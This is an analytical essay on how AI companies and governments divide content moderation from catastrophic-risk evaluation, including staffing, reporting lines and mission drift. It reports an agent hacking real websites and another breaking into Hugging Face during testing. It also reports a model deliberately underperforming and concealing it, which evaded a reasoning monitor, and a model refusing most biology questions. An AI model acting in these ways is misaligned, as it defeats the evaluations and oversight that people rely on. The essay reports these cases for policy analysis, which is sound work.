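Evaluators need several kinds of expertise that have little to do with classifiers, and the hardest to find may be in running uplift trials with human volunteers. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They express uplift (U) as the score of people with the model (HAI) divided by the score of people without it (H). If novices complete 4% of a task with a search engine and 20% with the model, U is 5. If novices can't do the task without the model, H is zero and U becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.

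Designing such a trial takes unusual judgement. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they need a harmless task that predicts performance on the dangerous one. They also have to worry more about missing a real effect than about a false discovery, which is the reverse of ordinary science. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying uplift, which they suggest setting at a fivefold increase. They argue that existing trials, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have had too few participants, lacked control groups or used inconsistent methods. A large trial can take months, by which time the company may have released another model.

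Few moderators have this training, but some researchers who study online harm do. The Google DeepMind team that studied persuasion needed much the same skills. An institution that hired behavioural scientists could use them in studies of both persuasion and biology, with virologists designing the biology tasks. This is an economy of scope, though it applies more to research than to daily moderation.

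Long agent tests need yet another kind of staff. Evaluators give a model tools and hours or days to complete a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network. Security engineers have to build the network, seal it off from the internet and interpret very long logs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, cites an evaluation in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it went back over old tests. Experience of reviewing posts wouldn't have helped anyone find that fault. Some evaluators also need security clearances to compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons programmes. An agency would gain little from putting hundreds of caseworkers through the same vetting.

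Moderators have to make fair decisions in very large numbers. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). About 398,000 users appealed, or some 2,200 a day, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, so the true number of mistakes could be much higher.

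Handling 2,200 appeals a day requires written procedures and reviewers who apply them consistently. Reviewers need local knowledge too, because a nickname for a politician can be a joke in one country and a call to violence in another, and training in virology doesn't help them tell the difference. Moderators in a public body may also have to defend their orders in court.

Some of moderators' most useful tools have no role in evaluation. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the same six months. More than four-fifths came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. Because hash matching finds only what somebody has already identified, it can't help evaluators look for abilities that nobody has seen before.

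Investigators who track serious misuse come closest to doing both content moderation and catastrophic risk evaluation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) applies the evaluators' concept of uplift to real attacks, examining how much AI added to their speed, scale and depth. The investigators have no control group, so they must estimate what the attackers would have managed without AI. But they see actual attackers, which laboratory evaluators rarely do, and each group could correct the other's estimates.

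### Recruitment and pay

Public bodies have to hire these people on public salaries. Britain's AI Security Institute has done this well. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. The paper calls the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warns against overstretching them, for instance by turning the institute into a research funder or having it lead the use of AI in public services. The paper doesn't discuss content moderation, but the warning would apply there at least as strongly, since caseloads grow and complainants expect a quick answer.

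An online safety regulator such as Ofcom recruits mostly from professions outside machine learning, including law, policy and investigations. If it merged with a safety institute, the new body would have to decide whether to put everyone on one pay scale. A single scale that the body could afford for all its staff would drive away machine-learning engineers, and a separate scale for engineers would annoy the lawyers. I expect most managers would find this tiresome but manageable, as hospitals and universities already pay different specialists very different salaries.

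Some engineers accept lower pay at an institute because they can test powerful models before release and work with other good engineers. They might stay in a combined body if it protected that work, but leave if managers kept moving them to urgent moderation cases.

The best staffing argument for a merger is that it could help the regulator hire engineers. The regulator needs a few who can tell whether a platform's classifier works as the company says it does. It may struggle to attract them, because they would have few technical colleagues to learn from in an office made up mostly of lawyers. A combined body could offer them a larger technical team and more varied problems. The institute would gain less, since it already has a large technical team.

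### Sharing without a merger

Software is the easiest thing to share. The AI Security Institute wrote Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models. An engineer supplies a set of tasks, a method for running the model on them and a rule for scoring the results. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Ofcom could use it now to test whether a chatbot produces illegal content. It would have to write its own tasks and scoring rules, but so would a merged body.

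An organisation can contract for expertise it needs only occasionally. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes its work with ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation that advises the company on how Claude should respond to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. Anthropic didn't need to buy ThroughLine or build a clinical department. Similarly, a regulator could hire a virologist for a week, and an institute could hire a linguist.

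Outsiders sometimes test a company's safeguards better than its own staff do. Mowshowitz concludes from the August risk report that the AI Security Institute finds new jailbreaks in Anthropic's safeguards much more effectively than Anthropic's other channels do. The institute's separation may be part of the reason, because its testers didn't build the system and have no product to release.

Such arrangements can break down, however. The institute has no legal power to demand access to models. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed only after 17 days. But merging the institute with Ofcom would have prevented the interruption only if Parliament had also given the new body the power to demand models, and Parliament could give the institute that power without a merger.

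Secondments, in which one body lends staff to another for a fixed period, work well for planned projects but badly in an emergency, because the two employers have to agree on pay, vetting and a return date. A single employer can reassign people without such an agreement. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers in its safeguards effort in the month before it launched Fable 5 by moving staff from various teams. Two public agencies would have trouble doing that in a month. However, Anthropic could do it because it employs many engineers, and merging two small agencies wouldn't create such a reserve.

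Private data is the hardest thing to share between separate bodies. A company's moderators and evaluators can both learn from real conversations, subject to its privacy rules, while an outside institute usually can't see them. This is a strong reason for companies to keep the two jobs close together, but a much weaker one for governments, because regulators and safety institutes don't run the chatbot or the classifier and don't have the traffic.

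Common ownership does not guarantee that people share what they know. When Anthropic's biology classifiers stayed off for eleven months, the company employed the people who wrote the rules, the people who built the classifiers and the people who ran the contractor platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so no flags reached the reviewers. A routine check that the classifier was running would probably have caught the fault, and separate organisations could run one too.

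### Gains and costs of mixing the jobs

A company gains a lot from sharing engineering between content moderation and catastrophic risk evaluation. Both jobs use the same traffic, the same models and often the same classifiers, so building everything twice would waste money and leave gaps between the two systems. This doesn't justify having one team do both jobs, because evaluators and moderators can share tools while working in different teams.

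Governments would gain less from a merger than the full value of sharing staff and tools, because separate institutions can already share some of them. As an invented example, suppose a regulator and an institute spend £200 million a year between them and could save £6 million by sharing software, engineers and behavioural scientists. If free tools, contracts and secondments already save £4 million of that, a merger adds £2 million, or 1% of the combined budget. If most of the budget goes on staff, a reorganisation that took up three working days of each person's time a year would cancel that gain.

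A merger would certainly cause some friction, because a body that publishes its speech rules and hears appeals would have to keep its biological test questions secret from most of its own employees, with separate computer systems and restricted offices. Those barriers would hinder the informal contact that was supposed to justify the merger. A government that wants a regulator to have better engineers could start by paying for them, or by letting the institute hire ten more and lend them to the regulator.

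## How AI companies divide the work

AI companies can organise content moderation and catastrophic risk evaluation however they like, and they gain more than governments do from sharing tools and data between the two. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, different staff do each job, and senior managers decide whether to release a model after hearing about both the dangers and the safeguards.

### Reporting lines at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

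At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several departments, brings the two jobs together. It receives one report on what a new model can do and another on the planned safeguards and how well they work. As OpenAI explained when it revised the *Preparedness Framework*, the group then judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model. The company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, the revised framework didn't identify the group's members, so outsiders couldn't tell how many of them were also responsible for launching products.

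The reporting lines below that group changed in July 2026, when OpenAI put safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety.

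In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin objects that no single team now sees the whole picture, although Jain presumably does. The merger with research has a clearer drawback, because the people who may find reasons to delay a model now belong to the same division as the people who build it. One benefit is that evaluators probably hear about new models earlier.

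Anthropic's moderators are in its Safeguards team, which includes policy writers, enforcement staff, investigators and engineers. Anthropic's list of its voluntary commitments places the Frontier Red Team separately, among the research teams that study future risks such as AI that does its own AI research. The Safeguards team also tests models, working with outside experts on subjects that the usage policy covers. Anthropic therefore splits testing between the two groups, with moderators checking whether a model follows the rules and researchers checking how dangerous it could be without them.

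Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also has rules on how the company selects outside reviewers and what access they get.

Google separates the two jobs most clearly. Laurie Richardson, who leads trust and safety across Google, and Helen King, who leads responsibility at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the models, both signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves each model for release, while other reviewers assess the applications that Google builds with it (Google, 2026). A model can therefore pass its catastrophic risk tests months before anyone decides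 what a particular app may do with it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage rules and accounts | Policy and investigations staff | Safeguards team | Trust & Safety |
| Dangerous capability tests | Research leaders under the head of safety | Frontier Red Team and other researchers | Google DeepMind |
| Release decision | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 policy) | DeepMind's Launch Review forum |
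| Directors' involvement | Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | AGI Futures Council, which includes Alphabet directors |

None of the three companies publishes how many people do each job or how often its leaders have rejected safety advice, though both figures would help outsiders more than an organisation chart would.

### GPT-6 Astra, from test to launch

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how evaluators' findings reach moderators. In August, OpenAI announced that the model had done too well in early tests to rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. By launch, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

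OpenAI's biological tests show how much judgement goes into deciding a model's risk level. OpenAI rates a model High, one step below Critical, if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It assumes that the novice's main difficulty is practical laboratory work, so it uses four sets of questions about failed experiments and hands-on knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for each set, including an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

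| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI classified it as High. OpenAI also said that two of those three thresholds might now be too easy to be informative, and that laboratory trials with people might change its conclusion.

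The tacit knowledge test shows why evaluators need to know what the moderators have done. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly (63.3%), below the threshold of 48. But it declined to answer some others fully, because OpenAI had trained it to refuse some dangerous questions. Counting those as correct raised the score to 54. An evaluator who didn't know about the refusal training could have concluded that Astra didn't know the answers. Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong, though, which would make 54 too high. OpenAI avoids this problem in its tests for the Critical biological level by using a version of the model trained to help even with dangerous requests. Astra didn't reach any of the thresholds in those tests.

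OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as after release. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, monitored every internal session in which the model used tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. The company also paused internal work that didn't comply.

OpenAI turned the cyber finding into a usage rule for the public. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains that at launch, Astra could review code for security flaws but not create exploits, which are programs that attack such flaws. OpenAI had said before the launch that a group of testers would get the advanced functions first and other defenders would get access later. Someone therefore had to decide which customers counted as defenders, which is closer to a moderator's work than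 to an evaluator's.

Monitoring continues after launch. OpenAI extended its internal monitoring for misaligned model behaviour to all outside use of Astra with tools. It also trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Another safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations, so that the model can take account of something the user said earlier.

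Evaluators also use information from moderators. OpenAI builds some of its tests from difficult conversations that real users had with earlier models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring and incident investigations among the sources for a risk assessment. The company may have to update its published report on a model after a serious incident, and it must consider an update every six months regardless.

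Anthropic turns evaluations into rules in much the same way. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with new kinds of weapon, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help a well-resourced attacker if it had no safeguards. With the next version, Anthropic gave only vetted people and organisations direct access to the Mythos model, and gave the general public Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards. A moderator who hears an appeal from a blocked biologist needs to know how confident the evaluators were, because a rule based on an uncertain judgement may deserve more exceptions.

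### Whether daily incidents crowd out rare risks

Supporters of separate teams say that if one team does both jobs, moderation incidents, which happen daily and get press coverage, will take staff and attention away from catastrophic risks, which may never happen. If they are right, combined teams should test for catastrophic risks less, later or less well after a moderation scandal.

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to tell the police. OpenAI decided that the conversations didn't meet its standard for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of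 serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police only after the shooting.

Later that month, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had relaxed the standard. Reviewers could now refer a user who hadn't mentioned a target, a method or a date. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new rule. It had also discovered that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

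The software flagged the conversations, people read them and the company closed the account. The failure came at the last step, when the reviewers had to decide whether there was enough evidence to justify giving a private conversation to the police. Catastrophic risk evaluators could hardly have helped, because the decision didn't depend on how capable the model was. The reviewers don't seem to have been short of time either, since a dozen people could discuss one account. An adviser on violent behaviour might have been useful, but OpenAI could have hired one without changing who reported to whom.

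There is little sign that the scandal damaged OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks. Six months later, the company was testing Astra and announcing unwelcome results. It reorganised its safety staff in July, but Constantin attributes this to streamlining before a stock market listing and doesn't mention moderation. The largest interruption of the year was also unrelated to moderation. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks to strengthen its internal safeguards after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

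Anthropic also moved staff towards severe risks when it doubled its safeguards effort before launching Fable 5. These examples are only modest evidence against the crowding-out claim. Companies announce when they move people onto catastrophic risks, but they have no reason to announce that a virology test started late because its engineers were busy with a harassment problem. Settling the question would require staffing records.

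In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reduced its moderation. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and refocused its automated systems on illegal and severe material, including terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Meta said it made these changes because it had been removing too much harmless speech. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes.

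Less than four weeks later, Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework*, which covers cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised not to release a model that posed a high risk in these areas until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing one whose risk was critical. Meta had agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish such a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework was therefore due regardless of the fact-checking cuts, and its publication does not show that they freed people for this work, as a believer in crowding out might conclude.

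Meta's case shows that a company can loosen its speech rules without loosening its promises about weapons. Meta kept enforcing its rules on the most severe material, which evaluators are most likely to care about, so the retreat was narrower than many headlines suggested. Removing the people who investigate terrorism would have been worse for both moderation and risk evaluation.

### What evaluators miss without deployment data

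People who want the two jobs closer together worry that evaluators who never see real use will test the wrong things. Good evidence supports this concern for common harms.

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI, which made Grok and owned X at the time, first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. A few days later, it said it had blocked Grok on X from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing.

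xAI already had a policy on severe risks. Its *Risk Management Framework*, from August 2025, dealt with biological, chemical and cyber misuse and with loss of control. It set a numerical target, that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This didn't help the women in the photographs, because an image editor that undresses strangers can score perfectly on questions about nerve agents.

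Any moderator with experience of intimate image abuse would have wanted to test the editor before release. Abusers had used "nudify" apps for years, so the problem was predictable without inside information. xAI controlled both the network and the model, so it already had all the access to data that a merger could offer. CNN reported that Elon Musk had objected to restrictions on Grok and that three leading members of xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before the scandal. If so, the scandal probably happened because the company's owner wanted fewer rules, and neither merging nor separating the teams would have changed that.

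Deployment data helps OpenAI build better tests for ordinary harms. By the time of Astra, its older tests in several categories had become so easy that they no longer showed differences between models. The company now uses cases that earlier models handled badly, many of them taken from real conversations. In some cases involving self-harm and violence, the user's intent becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. Such cases would be hard to invent without having read similar conversations. OpenAI notes that the cases are unusually hard, so the failure rates don't show how often the model fails with ordinary users.

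Deployment data is much less useful for biological weapons, because real attempts are so rare. OpenAI's evaluators got their virology questions from virologists, and for the Critical level they used unpublished measurements from laboratories. They would have learned little about whether Astra could design a virus from a million more ordinary conversations. Moderators can say which tricks people use to get past a refusal, which helps in testing the safeguards but doesn't show what the model could do without them.

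Evaluators may also come to need deployment data because a model might deliberately do badly on their tests. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. Astra did so only under instruction, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety rules less often than Sol. Still, if a test score could be falsely low, it would be valuable to check whether real users are getting more help than the score implies.

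Evaluation also turned out to need moderators' methods. Fortune reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the Hugging Face attack until a week after it happened. The agents were being tested at the time, and nobody was watching them as closely as a company watches a suspicious customer. OpenAI has since added monitoring and isolated its test environments better, and it based its monitoring of outside customers on the internal system. Each job can therefore use tools developed for the other.

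### Commercial pressure on both teams

Moderators and evaluators at an AI company both work for an employer that earns money by releasing models, and having separate managers doesn't protect them from that commercial pressure. Evaluators can delay a launch, and moderators can make a product less pleasant to use, as Anthropic found when Fable 5 refused most questions about biology. In both cases, the chief executive is usually the one who hears both the safety advice and the sales forecast.

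David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he thought rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care, and that the problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He repeated to NPR that the culture was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

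Robinson mainly criticizes "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, in a passage that appears in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Moderators work in much the same way, learning from past violations. The method is sensible when each mistake is small and the company can correct it, but poor for risks such as a pandemic. One way to read Robinson's complaint is that OpenAI treats catastrophic risks too much like moderation problems.

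That criticism is partly unfair to OpenAI's handling of Astra, since the company tested for catastrophic abilities first and restricted the model before anyone outside had misused it. It fits the Hugging Face attack better, because most of the new internal controls came after the failure. Robinson is one former employee, and we can't tell from his essay how many colleagues agree with him. But he led the writing of 12 launch reports, so he knows more than most people about how much time there was to write them.

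About a week before Robinson's interview with NPR, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. They warned in a public letter that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what information was involved, but even justified dismissals may make colleagues more cautious about speaking up. This is a particular problem for evaluators because a suppressed test result may never become public, while a moderator's mistake often does when a user complains.

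Commercial pressure sometimes favours safety work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about training models on human feedback, and nine were about safety evaluations. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful as well as less likely to insult its users, so even a company that cares only about sales has reason to pay for it. A finding that a model could help with a weapon brings no such benefit. The count is old, and it exaggerates the gap because it leaves out research published in other forms, such as the long reports that accompany new models.

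Companies can also give their moderators work that mainly protects the business. Anthropic advertised for someone to lead its Safeguards team's enforcement against people who use Claude's answers to train competing models. There may be a safety reason for this, since a copied model might lack the original's safeguards, but Anthropic would want to stop its competitors anyway. Investigators who work on these cases have less time for suspected terrorists. If other work is crowding out work on rare risks inside companies, tasks like this one may be as much to blame as harassment complaints.

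OpenAI's directors have an unusual legal duty that might reduce the pressure. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure, they required directors to consider only its mission, not its profits, in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, considers this the most important concession they obtained. But the duty applies to directors, while managers make most of the daily decisions about thresholds, staffing and deadlines. The mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, and a director could sincerely believe that a quick release serves it.

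*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several changes in the latest version of the company's framework, including stronger security, but says that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement rather than outside checks. Google presents the framework as one part of a larger set of responsibility and safety practices, so the governance section doesn't describe everything the company does. This is a fair defence, but it gives outsiders little to check.

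Outside testers are less exposed to commercial pressure, but the company still decides when they get the model and when it launches. Britain's AI Security Institute measured abilities that could help OpenAI's Astra evade monitoring, and found that the model had much more control over its visible reasoning than its predecessor. The institute didn't test whether Astra could get past a monitor. It also had limited time and couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent, which is how many customers use it. OpenAI published these limitations in the system card on the day it released the model.

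## Mission drift in bodies with two tasks

A government body that did both content moderation and catastrophic risk evaluation would have no product to sell, so it would escape the commercial pressure that AI companies face. Its managers would still have to choose between the jobs whenever they hired someone or planned a week's work. Critics of combined bodies expect mission drift, a gradual shift of effort away from an assigned task, and they expect testing to lose. Their argument has four premises:

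1. Staff time is limited, so an hour spent on one job is an hour lost to the other.
2. Ministers, legislators and journalists reward work whose results they can see.
3. They can see the results of moderation more easily than those of testing.
4. Managers move staff towards the work that brings rewards.

If all four are true, testing will shrink without anyone deciding that it should. Economists have studied the same problem in schools and factories.

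### One agent and two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard model and begins with a dispute about teachers' pay. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers will probably spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity or clear writing, which are hard to measure. The school is the principal, who sets the rewards, and the teacher is the agent, who decides how to divide the effort. For a combined safety body, the government is the principal and the head of the body is the agent, whose rewards are budgets, praise and promotion.

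A small invented example shows how the problem works. Let e1 be effort on moderation and e2 effort on testing. The agent earns 10 for each unit of moderation and 4 for each unit of testing. Effort becomes more tiring the more of it there is, and the total cost is (e1 + e2)²/2. The agent therefore chooses e1 and e2 to maximise

10e1 + 4e2 − (e1 + e2)²/2.

The cost depends only on total effort, so an extra unit costs the same whichever task it goes to. Because moderation pays 10 per unit and testing pays 4, the agent puts all its effort into moderation and none into testing. It stops at 10 units, since the next unit would cost more than 10.

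Now suppose there are two agents with one task each, and each has a cost of e²/2 for e units of work. The moderator supplies 10 units and the tester supplies 4, so testing rises from 0 to 4 without any loss of moderation. Much of this improvement comes from the capacity the second agent adds, so it only partly supports having separate bodies. A single agent would bear a cost of 98 to do all 14 units of work, while the two agents together bear 58.

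A fairer comparison gives each agent half the capacity. Each agent's cost is then e², so two half-size agents doing 5 units each have the same total cost, 50, as one full-size agent doing 10. The half-size moderator stops at 5 units and the half-size tester at 2.

| Arrangement | Moderation | Testing | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, free to choose | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two full-size agents | 10 | 4 | 14 |
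| Two half-size agents | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| One agent, half the capacity ring-fenced for testing | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| One agent, required to spend at least 4 units on testing | 6 | 4 | 10 |

With equal resources, separating the two tasks loses 5 units of moderation and gains 2 of testing. Ignoring the effort it saves, separation is worthwhile only if a unit of testing prevents at least two and a half times as much harm as a unit of moderation. People who worry about pandemics will readily accept that it does, but a woman waiting for a platform to remove an intimate picture may not.

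A ring-fence, which reserves budget, staff or decision power for one task, can have the same effect as separation. If the head of a combined body can't move the half of the staff reserved for testing, that half faces the same incentives as staff in a separate testing agency and produces the same result. Testing gets only 2 units in both cases, because protecting the staff doesn't raise the reward for their work.

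A stricter rule could require at least 4 units of actual testing. The agent would then add 6 units of moderation, bringing its total effort to 10. But this rule cuts the agent's net reward from 50 to 26, giving it a strong reason to evade the rule, perhaps by recording a study of rude chatbot answers as risk testing. Someone who understands the work would have to check that the testing was real.

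Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that an employer can get more work on a task by rewarding it or by restricting the alternatives, as an office does when it bans personal phone calls. They expect employers to rely on bans where performance is hard to measure, which they say explains much of the rigidity of bureaucracies.

They also come close to proving that the jobs should be separate. In their model, a principal who can divide many small tasks between two identical workers does best by giving the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. The first worker can then have strong incentives without neglecting anything important. But they warn that the model exaggerates how freely a principal can divide tasks and leaves out cases where one task makes another easier.

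### When moderation helps testing

The advice can reverse when one task makes the other easier. Suppose the government can reward only moderation, because it can't measure testing at all. In a simplified version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, which ignores luck in the visible results, the best reward for a unit of moderation is

B1 − k × B2,

where B1 and B2 are what an extra unit of moderation and of testing are worth to the public, and k is how much testing the agent drops for each extra unit of moderation. Say that moderation is worth 10 and testing 15. If each extra unit of moderation displaces half a unit of testing, the best reward is 10 − 7.5, or 2.5. If moderation instead makes testing easier, so that each unit adds half a unit of testing, the best reward is 17.5.

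For AI, k probably varies by activity. An engineer who improves a classifier for fraud may also improve the one for nerve agents, but a caseworker who handles another harassment report does not help with virology. Most of an online safety regulator's work is like the caseworker's, so on this reasoning a government that combined the jobs should be wary of judging the new body by its caseload.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that home renovation contracts seldom penalise lateness, although delays are common. A builder under pressure to finish quickly would neglect the careful work that the homeowner can't measure. Ministers would find it harder than homeowners to avoid applying this kind of pressure. They can promise to ignore the moderation figures, but few would keep that promise during a scandal about intimate images.

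### How one task becomes the mission

Civil servants rarely receive bonuses for results, so their careers may shape their work more than their pay does. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, supposes that an official's results depend on ability multiplied by effort, and that future employers try to infer ability from results. If employers ignore a task, the official has no reason to work at it. Without that effort, employers can't learn about ability from the results, so they have reason to keep ignoring them. If employers pay attention, the official works and the results become informative, which gives employers reason to keep paying attention.

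When an institution has two tasks, either one can become its mission. For example, students might be able to study mathematics or Latin, which are equally hard and valuable. If universities select on mathematics, students neglect Latin, and their Latin marks become a poor measure of how clever they are. An official can also split effort evenly between two tasks if employers weigh both results equally, but in one example a slight personal preference for one task is enough to make the official put all the effort into it.

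Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole developed the theory in *The economics of career concerns, part II* (1999). They conclude that having several missions weakens officials' incentives, especially when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders don't know which one the agency is pursuing. Such agencies also receive less autonomy, which would be a real loss for a safety institute. A body whose only stated purpose is "AI safety" would have a very fuzzy mission.

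This work changes the critics' argument. Visible results do attract effort, but their value to a career depends on who sees them. A tester whose work impresses a future employer may keep doing it even if no minister reads it.

### Why good intentions don't prevent drift

Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do*, a law article about American agencies, that drift can happen without the causes people often blame, which are lazy staff and capture (when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates). Even if officials want exactly what the legislature wants, the legislature can't be sure of that, so it watches their results and its rewards favour the ones it can measure. He predicts that agencies will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and also gets in the way of one that is easier to measure.

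An agency could try to solve this by finding better measures of the neglected goal, as evaluators have partly done for cyber risk. But Biber thinks agencies' habits and their staff's professional outlook generally discourage such innovation, because it would make the main mission harder to pursue.

He is also cautious about splitting agencies. He says it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land, because they would constantly interfere with one another and whoever coordinated them would face the original conflict again. Moderation and testing are easier to separate, since a safety institute can study a virus question without an online safety regulator's permission.

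Hiring specialists can sometimes change an agency's priorities without splitting it. A 1970 US law required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects. Agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers hired biologists and other environmental specialists to write the studies, and these specialists argued from inside for environmental protection, which the agencies had neglected. A regulator that had to publish biological risk assessments would similarly need virologists, who would probably complain loudly if managers reassigned them to harassment cases. Such complaints protect a task only while the specialists are senior enough to be heard.

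### The Financial Services Authority

Britain's Financial Services Authority is the closest historical parallel to a combined AI safety body, because both of its main jobs were meant to protect the public. Its conduct regulation covered how firms treated their customers, and its prudential regulation covered whether banks had enough capital and cash to survive. Weak banks are harder to spot than mistreated customers, because customers complain while a weak bank can look healthy for years. In October 2008, the Royal Bank of Scotland nearly ran out of money, and the government began a rescue that cost £45.5 billion.

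In December 2011, the FSA published a report on the failure of RBS, in which it admitted that its supervisors had paid too little attention to capital, liquidity and the quality of banks' assets. The best evidence of this neglect is that only one of the 61 major topics the FSA's board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned prudential risks at banks.

Critics of combined bodies would expect this, but it has other explanations. Most regulators and economists at the time believed that large banks were sound. Politicians were also pressing the FSA to interfere less, and Tony Blair, then prime minister, complained in 2005 that respectable companies found the FSA a hindrance. A regulator with no responsibility for customers would have worked under the same belief and pressure.

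The FSA also did badly at conduct regulation. While it was in charge, banks sold payment protection insurance to many people who didn't need it or couldn't claim on it, and firms later paid about £38 billion in compensation. If protecting customers had simply displaced work on solvency, the FSA should have protected them better. The FSA may have been too lenient in general, which is a different problem from mission drift.

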